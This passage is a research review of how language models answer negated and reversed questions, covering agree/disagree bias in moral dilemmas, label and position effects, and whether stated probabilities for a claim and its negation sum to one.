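The pooled figures of 24% and 23% for the small open-weight models are what one would expect if those models ignored "not" and answered the same question twice. Elkins and Chun conclude that they did, but this doesn't fit the robbery dilemma, where ignoring "not" would have produced about 52% agreement with both proposals. It also doesn't fit a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably holds both terrorists and civilians. The small models always agreed that the soldier should fire and never agreed that the soldier should not. Elkins and Chun present this as a case of ignored negation, but the answers are coherent, and a model that ignored "not" would have agreed with both proposals.

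The models may also have misunderstood what they were supposed to agree or disagree with. The prompt did not define agreement, so a model could answer "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" to express disapproval of the robbery. This is plausible because the US models always agreed that the repairman should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store, but almost never agreed that he should not rob it.

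Human coding of the reasoning also suggests that some answers came from misunderstanding. Two annotators read 198 responses and recorded the stance each one expressed. In 13% of them, the reasoning contradicted the "agree" or "disagree" that came before it. The rate was 32% for the small open-weight models, 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones. There were only about 14 coded responses per dilemma, too few to estimate how often this happened in the robbery case.

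The same coding showed that the one-word verdicts overstated support for the acts. Of 102 coded responses that counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not endorse the act. In 25 of those, the reasoning opposed it, and most of the rest were uncertain or refused to judge. The 38% is not an estimate for all of the roughly 27,000 responses, because Elkins and Chun deliberately oversampled responses to negated proposals, where such errors were more common.

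After adjustment for how the coded sample was chosen, an estimated 34% of responses truly supported the act under "should" and 26% under "should not". In the one-word verdicts, however, average endorsement across the 16 models rose from about 28% under "should" to 42% under "should not". The coded sample is small, but much of this apparent rise seems to come from counting "disagree" as support.

Elkins and Chun also tested whether a model could replace the human coders. GPT-4o mini matched the human label 81% of the time but never used the categories for uncertainty, refusal or an act that is permissible but not required. Two classifier models that agree with each other, as in Huang's study, could therefore both be missing the same kinds of answer.

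#### Could rejecting both be coherent?

A model that considers an act optional can coherently reject both proposals, since "should" and "should not" are contraries. The small open-weight models' deviation of −0.54 means that at least 54% of their paired answers rejected both.

Elkins and Chun acknowledge this and reply that models almost never took the middle position. Only one of the 198 coded responses called an act permissible but not required. Even with the 12 uncertain responses and 11 refusals included, 12% took neither side, far less than the 54% needed.

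This reply is fairly strong, but the models wrote their reasoning after choosing "agree" or "disagree", so a model that considered the act optional had to pick a side first and might then have argued for it. A fairer test would offer "neither" as an answer or ask for the reasoning first. Results from the two versions of Grok 4.1 suggest that reasoning first would help. Across Elkins and Chun's four wordings, answers varied by 47 percentage points in the version without reasoning and by 20 in the version with it.

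Even if an act is optional, that doesn't justify agreeing both that one should do it and that one should not. The Chinese models' deviation of +0.16 means that they agreed with both in at least 16% of their paired answers, and commercial models did so in at least 34% on the medical dilemmas. The Chinese models' average deviation is much smaller than that of the small open-weight models, but it is clearer evidence of incoherence. The only defense would be that the dilemmas involve two real obligations that conflict.

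#### The Negation Sensitivity Index

Elkins and Chun summarize each model with a Negation Sensitivity Index, which is its highest endorsement rate under any wording minus its lowest. For a plain "should" and "should not" pair, the index equals the size of the sum deviation. For example, the US models' endorsement of robbery rose from 40% to 98%, so both are 0.58.

The published rankings, however, use four wordings, and the other two change more than the negation. In the robbery case, the first is that the father should save his daughter even if it means robbing the store, and the second is that he should not save her if it means robbing the store. A model might reject the second because it seems to mean that he should let his daughter become disabled, which is a different question from whether robbery is wrong. On this four-wording index, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.86, Claude Haiku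 4.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.18.

GLM-4.6's average sum deviation was only 0.01 in absolute value, but its index was 0.36. Either the longer proposals changed its answers or its deviations on different dilemmas canceled out.

Random variation also inflates the index, because the highest of four noisy rates will exceed the lowest even if wording has no effect. Correcting for this lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07. The correction changed the highest scores much less, and all 16 models varied more than chance would explain.

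Financial, military and business dilemmas produced larger swings than medical ones, with average indices of 0.63 to 0.65 compared with 0.36. Elkins and Chun treat this as exploratory, because each field had only two dilemmas. The low medical figure is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle the hospital case.

### "Permissible" and "impermissible"

No published experiment seems to have asked models both whether an act is "permissible" and whether the same act is "impermissible", then measured whether the answers were consistent. The closest studies use "allow" and "forbid", "should" and "should not", or, in Huang's case, "approve" and "oppose". All three pairs leave room for a middle position, so a model that answers "no" to both questions may be taking that position rather than contradicting itself.

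"Permissible" and "impermissible" would largely avoid this argument. The prefix may also help, as it did in Hasan and colleagues' study. But Rugg's respondents were reluctant to say "yes" to either of two strong words, and models might be similarly reluctant with "impermissible".

Asking whether the act is required would also help explain why a model rejects both "should" and "should not". The table shows the answers to expect if the model judges the act optional, if it tends to answer "no", and if it treats "impermissible" as "permissible".

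| Reason for rejecting both "should" and "should not" | "Is it permissible?" | "Is it impermissible?" | "Is it required?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| considers the act optional | yes | no | no |
| favors the word "no" | no | no | no |
| misreads the negation, and would allow the act | yes | yes | no |
| misreads the negation, and would forbid the act | no | no | no |

The second and fourth rows are identical, so the tester would also need to ask about acts that the model clearly allows. For those acts, only the pull toward "no" would still produce "no" to both of the first two questions. The prompt should define "permissible" as "not forbidden", so that the model doesn't take it to mean that some rule expressly allows the act.

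## Experiments that separate the moral judgment from the form of the answer

Suppose that in the hospital case a model answers "no" to "Do you approve of overriding the refusal? Answer yes or no", and "no" again when "oppose" replaces "approve". Both replies give the negative verdict, use the word "no" and pick the last option in the prompt, so reversing the question can't show which of these the model is biased toward. Cheung and colleagues faced this problem when they found that most of their models leaned toward "no". Huang designed an experiment to solve it, using 19 of their dilemmas word for word and adapting one more.

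### Splitting a pair of answers into stance and bias

Huang scores both answers by whether they endorse the same course of action. In the hospital case, let p+ be the share of replies that endorse overriding when "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?"). Let p− be the share that endorse overriding when "no" endorses it ("Do you oppose?"). Then

z = p+ + p− − 1

is the stance, from −1 (always against overriding) to +1 (always for it), and

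b = p+ − p−

is the bias, from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "approve" 30% of the time and "yes" to "oppose" 20% of the time. It then answers "no" to "oppose" 80% of the time, so p+ is 0.3 and p− is 0.8. The stance is 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = +0.1, a slight lean toward overriding, and the bias is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5.

The formula for z looks like the formula for the sum deviation, but the sum deviation adds the two rates of "yes". In this example, the sum deviation is 0.3 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.5, which is b.

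| Model | "Yes" to "approve" | "Yes" to "oppose" | Stance z | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firmly for overriding | 100% | 0% | +1 | 0 |
| always says "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| the example above | 30% | 20% | +0.1 | −0.5 |

### Crossing the question with the order and the labels

Huang put the 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The dilemmas concern acts such as sacrificing one person to save others, redistributing money and assisting a suicide. Huang ran most models at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. The main results use 18 dilemmas because several Claude models refused to answer the other two, which are about a vet.

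The first step was to ask each version of the question with the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" first, and the published components imply about −0.48 with "no" first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the bias toward the word "no" regardless of its position. Half the difference, −0.21, is the bias toward the last option.

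This still leaves the word "no" tied to the negative verdict. To separate them, Huang told models to answer with a letter, "A" for yes and "B" for no, and swapped the meanings in other prompts. Combining the two questions, the two meanings and the two printed orders gives eight versions. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for one letter, because each letter means "yes" half the time. It also cancels any preference for the first or last option, as well as the model's stance on the dilemma. Any remaining preference is for the affirmative or negative verdict itself. A positive value is verdict attachment, a pull toward the affirmative verdict.

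The table compares two models that were both running without reasoning. Negative values are pulls toward "no", toward "B" or toward the last option.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Bias with "yes or no" | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| of which the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| of which the position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Pull toward one letter | −0.40 | −0.12 |
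| Pull toward a position, with letters | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" in at least 91% of pairs when the prompt listed "yes" first. When letters replaced the words, it had almost no preference for the negative verdict and tended to choose "B", whichever verdict "B" stood for. The model gave many unusable replies, so its yes/no figures cover 43% of the planned sets of matched answers and its letter figures cover only 11 of the 18 dilemmas. But with digits, which produced usable answers on all 18, its preference between verdicts was also small, at −0.13.

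Luna looks almost unbiased in the yes/no test, but when it answered with letters, it chose the letter that meant "yes" in 71% of trials. A coherent model would have done so in exactly half. Luna therefore affirmed both "approve" and "oppose" in at least 42% of pairs. The result was similar with the digits 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

#### How a balanced test can miss a bias

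Luna would pass a test that reverses the question and balances the printed order, with a remaining bias of −0.03. But such a test measures only the combined effect of the word and the verdict, so two opposite biases can cancel out. If Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict is as strong with words as with letters, a bias of about −0.45 toward the word "no" would hide it.

It is unclear whether this happened. When the labels were the Chinese words for "yes" and "no", with their meanings balanced, Luna had almost no preference between them (+0.02). Between "I do" and "I do not", it leaned toward "I do" (+0.29). Neither result suggests a strong aversion to affirmative words. The attachment may instead arise only when the model has to look up what a label means. In either case, a tester who saw only the coherent yes/no answers would have no warning that the answers would become incoherent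 once the labels changed.

### What the revised version changed

The first version of Huang's paper, from July 2026, concluded that the bias followed the printed label and that verdict attachment was about zero in every frontier model. It tested five such models in this part of the experiment, and the revised version still puts all five between −0.06 and +0.05 with letters at comparable settings. But the conclusion did not extend to the models added later. Nine of the 23 configurations had a positive verdict attachment with a 95% interval that excluded zero. They came from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, a setting the first version had not included.

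Another part of the first conclusion also mostly holds: the lean toward "no" is not a disposition to reject proposals. When the answers were letters, digits or signs, no configuration had a bias toward the negative verdict stronger than −0.15, far smaller than the yes/no biases of Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

A result in the supplement qualifies the revised version's most striking number. The "approve" and "oppose" questions differ by one word. Huang reran the experiment on three models with a pair of complete questions instead, each about a different course of action. In the hospital case, these might be "Do you override the refusal?" and "Do you respect the refusal?" Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.39 to +0.13 with signs and from +0.38 to +0.07 with digits. None of the three new values was distinguishable from zero. Luna's lean toward the word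 "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29.

This is strong evidence against a general tendency in Luna to affirm. The prompts still used "A" for yes and "B" for no, so a fixed preference for "yes" should have persisted after the change. Luna's tendency to answer "yes" seems to depend on being asked whether it approves or opposes. In Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the lean toward "no" became stronger with the complete questions. A component of bias measured this way is therefore specific to both the model and the way the question is reversed.

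### Could the models have been neutral?

"Approve" and "oppose" are contraries, so a model with no view on the hospital case could coherently answer "no" to both. Its b would then be −1 even though it had no bias. Huang treats the two as complements but acknowledges that yes/no answers alone can't fully justify this.

The results with letters are the best evidence against this objection. A neutral model would also choose the letter for "no" both times, producing a strong pull toward the negative verdict. Sonnet 4.5 showed no such pull with letters and only a weak one with digits, so neutrality can explain little of its −0.91. A comparison with GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning supports this. By Huang's count, that model was near a tie between the two courses of action on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and Sonnet 4.5 was on all 18, yet GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias toward either word.

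Huang also points out that 97.5% of free-text replies committed to a course of action. This is weaker evidence, because at least one prompt began with "You must decide" and asked for a single course of action.

### Why the bias peaks where a model is undecided

Huang summarizes a model's bias with two numbers. Susceptibility, m, is how far a wording shifts the model along its own scale of moral stance. Decisiveness, s, describes how sharply the answers switch as the stance, θ, moves from against to for. A small s means a sharp switch. The two members of a pair then have endorsement rates of

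p+ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p− = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

Suppose m is −0.1 and s is 0.2, close to the fitted values for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning.

| Stance θ | p+ | p− | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | σ(−0.5) = 0.38 | σ(0.5) = 0.62 | −0.24 |
| +0.8 (strongly for) | σ(3.5) = 0.97 | σ(4.5) = 0.99 | −0.02 |

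The wording shifts the model equally far in both rows, but the shift changes many answers on the steep middle of the curve and almost none on the flat end. A model's average bias therefore depends on how many of the dilemmas are close calls for it, and two studies can report different averages even if the model is equally susceptible in both.

Decisiveness and sampling temperature are easy to confuse because both affect how variable the answers look. Huang measured them separately in two small open-weight models. The temperature that best fit the sampled answers was about 1, which was the setting used. The fitted s was 0.27 to 0.30 and roughly halved when the models reasoned before answering.

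If m and s describe the model, they should predict its bias on new dilemmas. Huang fixed the predictions for ten new dilemmas before decoding Haiku 4.5's binary answers to them. The predictions were close on average. The predicted pull toward the word "no" was −0.44 and the observed pull was −0.49. For the pull toward the last option, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the old average would have been more accurate.

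Eighteen dilemmas are also too few for precise estimates. In Huang's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. That shortfall matters little for a bias of −0.91 but a lot for one of −0.05.

### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering shrank the largest biases. With "yes" printed first, the bias went from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5, and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Claude Opus 5. With letters, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 at low reasoning effort and to +0.23 at high effort.

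GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, was more biased with reasoning. Its bias was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove the problem.

A reasoning setting is also a poor indicator of how much a model reasoned. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls and Claude Sonnet 5 in 99.1%. Comparing "no reasoning" with "low reasoning" in these models therefore mostly compares answers produced without reasoning in both settings.

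Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind a model's identifier stay fixed, but the software serving the model may change. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers from June and August 2026 and found that a measure of its preference for a printed position roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its bias on reversed questions stayed at −0.27. The model also stopped reasoning at the low setting and began refusing to answer the two dilemmas about a vet. Anyone who merges answers collected weeks apart needs to repeat some of the earlier questions first.

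### Ratings and free text

If the form of the answer causes most of the bias, readouts that avoid "yes" and "no" should agree with one another. Each configuration rated the acceptability of both courses of action in 24 combinations of scale, wording, direction and action. The resulting stance varied across these forms with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the typical configuration, about 90% of that variance came from the form and the rest from random differences between runs, so repeating one wording many times would have missed most of the variance.

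Huang also collected free-text decisions for 21 of the 23 configurations. Two models classified the replies. Both labeled 22,471 of them as committing to a decision, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Their disagreements were about whether a reply committed to a decision at all, and people who checked the hardest cases also found this difficult to judge.

Within each configuration, the free-text decisions correlated across dilemmas with the graded ratings (median r = 0.87) and equally well with z, the stance extracted from reversed yes/no questions. This supports the split into stance and bias, because z ordered the dilemmas in much the same way even though it was extracted from answers that were often heavily biased. The correlations don't show that the levels match, however, because a readout that made every act look somewhat more acceptable would correlate just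 as well.

Consistent models can still disagree completely with each other. In a dilemma that takes place in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial act +0.99 and Luna, run without reasoning, rated it −0.99, and neither rating varied much across wordings.

### Option labels in older models

Oh and Demberg found much less stability in models from 2023 and 2024. They used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which was better. The table shows how often the model's choice changed when the prompt changed but the two outcomes stayed the same. Choosing at random would change the choice in 50% of cases.

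| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two labels trade places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The two outcomes trade places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |

A preference for a printed position fits Mistral's results better than a preference for one label, which is Oh and Demberg's explanation. A model that always chose "Case 1" would also have switched outcomes when their experiment swapped the labels, and Mistral rarely did. A position preference fits because only the last change moves the outcomes to different positions.

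Such preferences can look like moral values when a dataset is unbalanced. In about three quarters of the scenarios that pitted pets against humans in a 2024 study by Takemoto, "Case 1" was the option that spared the pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to value pets above people. When Oh and Demberg regenerated the scenarios with each attribute balanced across the labels, several models' apparent preferences changed substantially.

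Across 16 versions of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice every time in only 12.6% of dilemmas, and the smaller models did so in at most 1.3%. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason about such dilemmas. In a control experiment where one outcome killed people and the other spared them, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, which rules out a general inability to pick the clearly better outcome.

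Huang's curve predicts the same contrast for a model that is nearly undecided on the dilemmas and much more decided on the clear cases. The instability therefore doesn't show that the models were unable to reason about the dilemmas.

### When "yes" changes its meaning

In Huang's experiment, "yes" to "Do you oppose?" has a clear meaning. "Yes" is harder to interpret when the question contains "not", because languages have different conventions for answering such questions. In reply to "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?", "yes" means "I agree" under one convention and "I don't agree" under the other, where it confirms the whole negative statement. Linguists usually place English in the first group and Japanese in the second. German and French each have a special word for rejecting a negative statement, "doch" in German and "si" in French.

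In October 2026, Huang and colleagues reported a test of these conventions in eight models and six languages. They collected 1.1 million replies to questions about up to 105 short moral stories. Some prompts required a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no", so that the researchers could compare the opening word with the judgment in the rest of the sentence. The table shows how often the opening word followed the first convention for three ways of asking, averaged over the models.

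| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not agree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| French | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| German | 97% | 58% | 59% |
| Chinese | 96% | 21% | 47% |
| Japanese | 80% | not tested | 42% |
| Korean | 77% | 41% | 42% |

No single rule works even within one language. In English, "yes" nearly always meant "it was wrong" after "Wasn't it wrong?", but it usually meant "I don't agree" after "Do you not agree?". The share of answers to "Do you not agree?" that followed the same convention as "Wasn't it wrong?" ranged from 1% to 50% across models.

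The models' judgments hardly changed when the questions were negated. After negative questions, scores based on a fixed reading of the opening word had a median correlation of only 0.67 with scores based on the full sentences in the same replies. The full-sentence scores correlated at 0.94 with scores from free sentences, which had no required opening. Moving from plain to negative questions lowered the average correlation with people's English ratings of the stories from 0.60 to 0.25 for the opening word, but left it at 0.63 for free sentences.

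This depends on a model's reading of the sentences. Three checks with stronger models or settings gave the same reading in 93% to 96% of the cases where the opening word of a reply to a negative question conflicted with the sentence that followed. Native speakers checked replies in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, but not in French or Korean.

Plain questions avoid this ambiguity, but the answers can still be biased. Huang and colleagues found a lean toward "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. The lean averaged −0.11, measured as half the difference between the two endorsement rates, which corresponds to a sum deviation of −0.22. Some of it may be coherent, because one of the question pairs was "wrong" and "right", and an ordinary harmless act might be neither. Consistent with this, the lean was larger for acceptable acts than for serious wrongs.

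Huang and colleagues also had models choose between letters that stood for full statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". The models tended to choose the statement that repeated the question's own word, by 0.08 on average, and the statement listed second, by 0.05. Reversing the order of the options corrects only the preference for the second statement. Correcting the preference for the repeated word also requires asking the question once with "support" and once with "oppose".

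## Whether stated probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one

Asking a model for a numerical probability avoids one problem in the moral experiments, which is that a model may favor a particular answer word. Some models still give a claim and its negation probabilities that don't sum to one, while others almost always give probabilities that do. To interpret either result, it helps to know how well people do and what was in each model's context when it answered.

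### The human baseline

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reviews research in which people's probabilities for an event and its negation sum to about one when the negation is explicit and the task is clear. With three or more alternatives, people's probabilities usually sum to more than one.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains both patterns. It holds that people weigh the evidence for a hypothesis against the evidence for its alternative, then report the hypothesis's share of the total. When asked about the negation, they make the same comparison and report the other share, so the two sum to one. But people see less evidence for an alternative when nobody spells out what it includes.

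Suppose a patient has exactly one of three illnesses, A, B or C, and the evidence for each seems worth 2 points. "Not A" covers both B and C, but because it doesn't name them it seems worth 3 points instead of 4. A person then gives A a probability of 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4 and "not A" a probability of 0.6, which sum to one. But B and C also get 0.4 each when judged in turn, so the probabilities of the three illnesses sum to 1.2. Replacing "not A" with "B or C" should raise the probability from 0.6 to as much as 4/6, or about 0.67.

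Even when people judge only two complementary events, their probabilities sometimes fail to sum to one. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz described superadditive judgments in 1999, in which the probabilities sum to less than one. Huang, Busemeyer, Ebelt and Pothos (2025) asked 1,451 Americans, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states, and found large mismatches between the answers. For the 553 participants whose answers Imannezhad and colleagues reused, the sum of the two candidates' probabilities in a state differed from one by 0.248 on average. Participants had judged both candidates within the same short block of questions.

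The election result conflicts with support theory less than it seems to, because support theory concerns the average sum. For example, sums of 0.75 and 1.25 each differ from one by 0.25, but their average is exactly one. The conflict is also weaker because the questions named the rival candidate instead of stating a negation, and the instructions asked for first impressions.

### Earlier models and a pull toward 0.5

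Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They did not ask for the probability of "not A" by itself. Instead they combined several answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The probability of A, plus the probability of B without A, minus the probability of "A or B" should equal zero, because "A or B" happens either with A or with B alone. All four models' sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's, and the deviation depended on how many more terms a sum added than it subtracted. The deviation was smaller in the larger models, though no model was fully coherent.

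One explanation is that each answer is pulled toward 0.5. In the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment that Zhu and Griffiths apply to models, a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and blends the result with a prior expectation of strength β that favors neither side. If the person's underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, each answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. The equation above adds two answers and subtracts one, which leaves an extra 0.1, so the total is +0.1 instead of zero.

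The Bayesian Sampler pulls stated probabilities toward 0.5, and the two shifts cancel in a negation pair. Underlying probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, become 0.66 and 0.34, which still sum to one. But three equally likely alternatives become about 0.367 each and sum to 1.1. The Bayesian Sampler therefore predicts the same contrast between pairs and longer lists as support theory, for a different reason. Because of this contrast, the incoherence Zhu and Griffiths found does not imply that the models they tested would have failed a negation test.

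### GPT-5 and the election questions

Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same election questions in November 2025. They ran it 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one human participant. In each run, the model answered 78 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 100.

The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates differed from one by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people. GPT-5's total error over the 1,659 pairs was about seven percentage points. In Missouri, for example, it put Trump about 82 points ahead of Biden, so it wasn't simply answering 50 each time.

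However, the researchers asked GPT-5 one question at a time but kept the last seven questions and answers in the prompt. The six questions about single events, one for each of two candidates in three states, came first. When GPT-5 gave a probability for the second candidate in a state, the prompt therefore always included its answer for the first, and it could have subtracted that number from 100.

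Imannezhad and colleagues argue that memory should have only a minor effect, but they did not vary how much context the model had. People also had the related questions close together and did much worse, so GPT-5 clearly made better use of that proximity. The result doesn't show what probabilities GPT-5 would have given in two separate conversations.

GPT-5 was not coherent in every respect. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events happening together, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of the events alone, compared with 58.5% of people's judgments.

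### Separate conversations with newer models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides better evidence about independent answers. Potash asked seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each question in a separate conversation. The models' probabilities for a claim and its negation almost always summed to one.

These questions included records, such as a news source's history of accurate and inaccurate reports, and the models could reason from them before answering. A model that calculates the same underlying probability when asked about a claim and about its negation will give answers that sum to one. Questions such as whether a hospital may override a refusal give a model much less to calculate.

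The same models did worse when a question depended on something they had to infer. Suppose a model thinks a source is careful with probability 0.7. It gives the source's claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The claim's overall probability should then be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

If the model instead answers 0.85 for the claim when asked directly and 0.15 for its negation, it passes the negation test but contradicts its other answers. This gap averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had a gap about three times as large as Opus 5.5's on the log-odds scale that Potash used.

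### Jev and Qwen on 480 pairs

The most detailed study of negation pairs is by Li and colleagues, who compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B's next-token and stated probabilities. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 items, the task was to classify a hypothesis as definitely true given a premise ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or possibly either ("neutral"). In the other 60, the task was to judge whether passages from a medical paper supported a yes, no or inconclusive answer to a research question.

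For each label, Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?"

| | Jev | Qwen, next-token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute sum deviation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean sum deviation | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

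Qwen's next-token probabilities were least coherent for the label "entailment". The average probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". The second should have been 0.89 for the two to sum to one, so the sum deviation was −0.47. Both averages were below 0.5, the first much further below than the second.

Qwen's stated probabilities for a claim and its negation had a sum more than 0.1 away from one less often than Jev's did, but their sum was about twice as far from one on average. Most of Qwen's stated probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05. Two such probabilities sum to exactly one if they differ, and miss by 0.9 if they are the same.

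#### Confidence, noise and double negatives

A confident system can look coherent merely because its probabilities are extreme. If it gives a claim at least 0.95 and the negation at most 0.05, the sum must be within 0.05 of one. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's next-token readout gave the claim probabilities within 0.10 of each other. Jev's sums differed from one by 0.028 and Qwen's by 0.257. This gap of 0.229 is the same as in the full sample, so a difference in confidence doesn't explain it.

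Jev's average miss fell from 0.142 on the claims it was least sure about to 0.018 on those it was surest about. Qwen's next-token miss fell only from 0.296 to 0.272, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain its incoherence. On the premise-and-hypothesis items, Qwen missed by more when human annotators had disagreed about the label, but Jev showed no clear pattern.

Random variation between repeated calls explains little of Jev's mismatch and even less of Qwen's. A coherent system as noisy as Qwen's next-token readout would give sums that differ from one by only about 0.006.

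Double negatives are another possible cause. "The label is not contradiction" means that the hypothesis is not definitely false, which is easy to misread, and so is "The label is not negative." However, removing both labels raised Qwen's average miss from 0.293 to 0.385, because they had been among its most coherent. This suggests that misreading them was not the main cause of Qwen's result.

#### Three labels instead of two

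Li and colleagues also asked whether the label was "either" of the other two, which means the same as "not X" but has no negative word. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so coherent probabilities must average one third for the single labels and two thirds for their complements, whichever label is correct. The table shows the average probability of "yes" for each form of question.

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, next-token | Qwen, stated |
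|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Jev overrates a single label by 0.047 on average, which explains both this excess, despite its resemblance to the human pattern, and most of Jev's mismatch on negation pairs. The error counts once in a negation pair and three times in the sum over three labels, where it adds 0.14.

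A pull toward 0.5 can explain only part of this. A pull strong enough to raise the single-label average from 0.333 to 0.380 would lower the average for complements to 0.620. Jev's average for "either Y or Z" was close to this, at 0.624, but its average for "not X" was 0.674. Support theory also fits poorly, because it predicts that naming the two remaining labels would raise their probability, but naming them lowered it in both Jev and Qwen.

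Qwen's next-token probabilities for the three labels summed to only 0.71. They were too low for all three forms of question, and lowest relative to the coherent average for "either Y or Z". Trouble with the word "not" can't explain this pattern. A bias toward "no" could explain some of it, but Li and colleagues did not replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, so they can't separate that bias from a reluctance to endorse broad statements.

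#### Opposite errors from the same model

Qwen's two readouts used the same weights and questions, but their mean sum deviations had opposite signs, so either one alone would have suggested a bias that the other contradicts. Neither readout is coherent, so neither can safely be treated as Qwen's actual judgment. The choice of readout also affects comparisons between models. Jev's advantage over Qwen is nearly fivefold against one readout and about twofold against the other.

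The sums for Jev and for Qwen's stated probabilities both exceeded one by an average of 0.054, but most of Jev's excess came from the plain statements and most of Qwen's from the negated ones. Lowering the probabilities of negated statements in both systems would therefore help Qwen but would not correct Jev's main error, which is in the plain statements.

Li and colleagues tested only one general-purpose model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Their results don't show how coherent Qwen would be if it reasoned first, or whether readouts of larger models differ as much.

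### Is it the negation or just the rewording?

A model's answer can change when a question is reworded without any change in meaning, so a mismatch in a negation pair isn't evidence of a special difficulty with complements if rewording alone moves answers by as much. Jev's mismatch on negation pairs may be due to rewording, because its answers to "not X" and the equivalent "either Y or Z" differed by about the same amount, 0.060 on average.

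To test whether general sensitivity to wording explains the incoherence, Imel and Qi also paraphrased every statement in their two-outcome worlds. In Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 3-4B, switching to the opposite outcome produced a discrepancy two to ten times larger than paraphrasing did. Sensitivity to wording therefore can't account for most of the incoherence in these small models.

Imel and Qi had each model play a member of a group, and the prompt gave the model's previous probability for a claim along with those of its neighbors. When they reversed the claim, they also replaced each probability p with 1 − p, so that both prompts carried the same information. In 2,304 situations from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's two answers summed to 1.18 on average. When the prompt also included the original source text, the average fell to 0.89, so whether the sum was above or below one depended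 on the information available.

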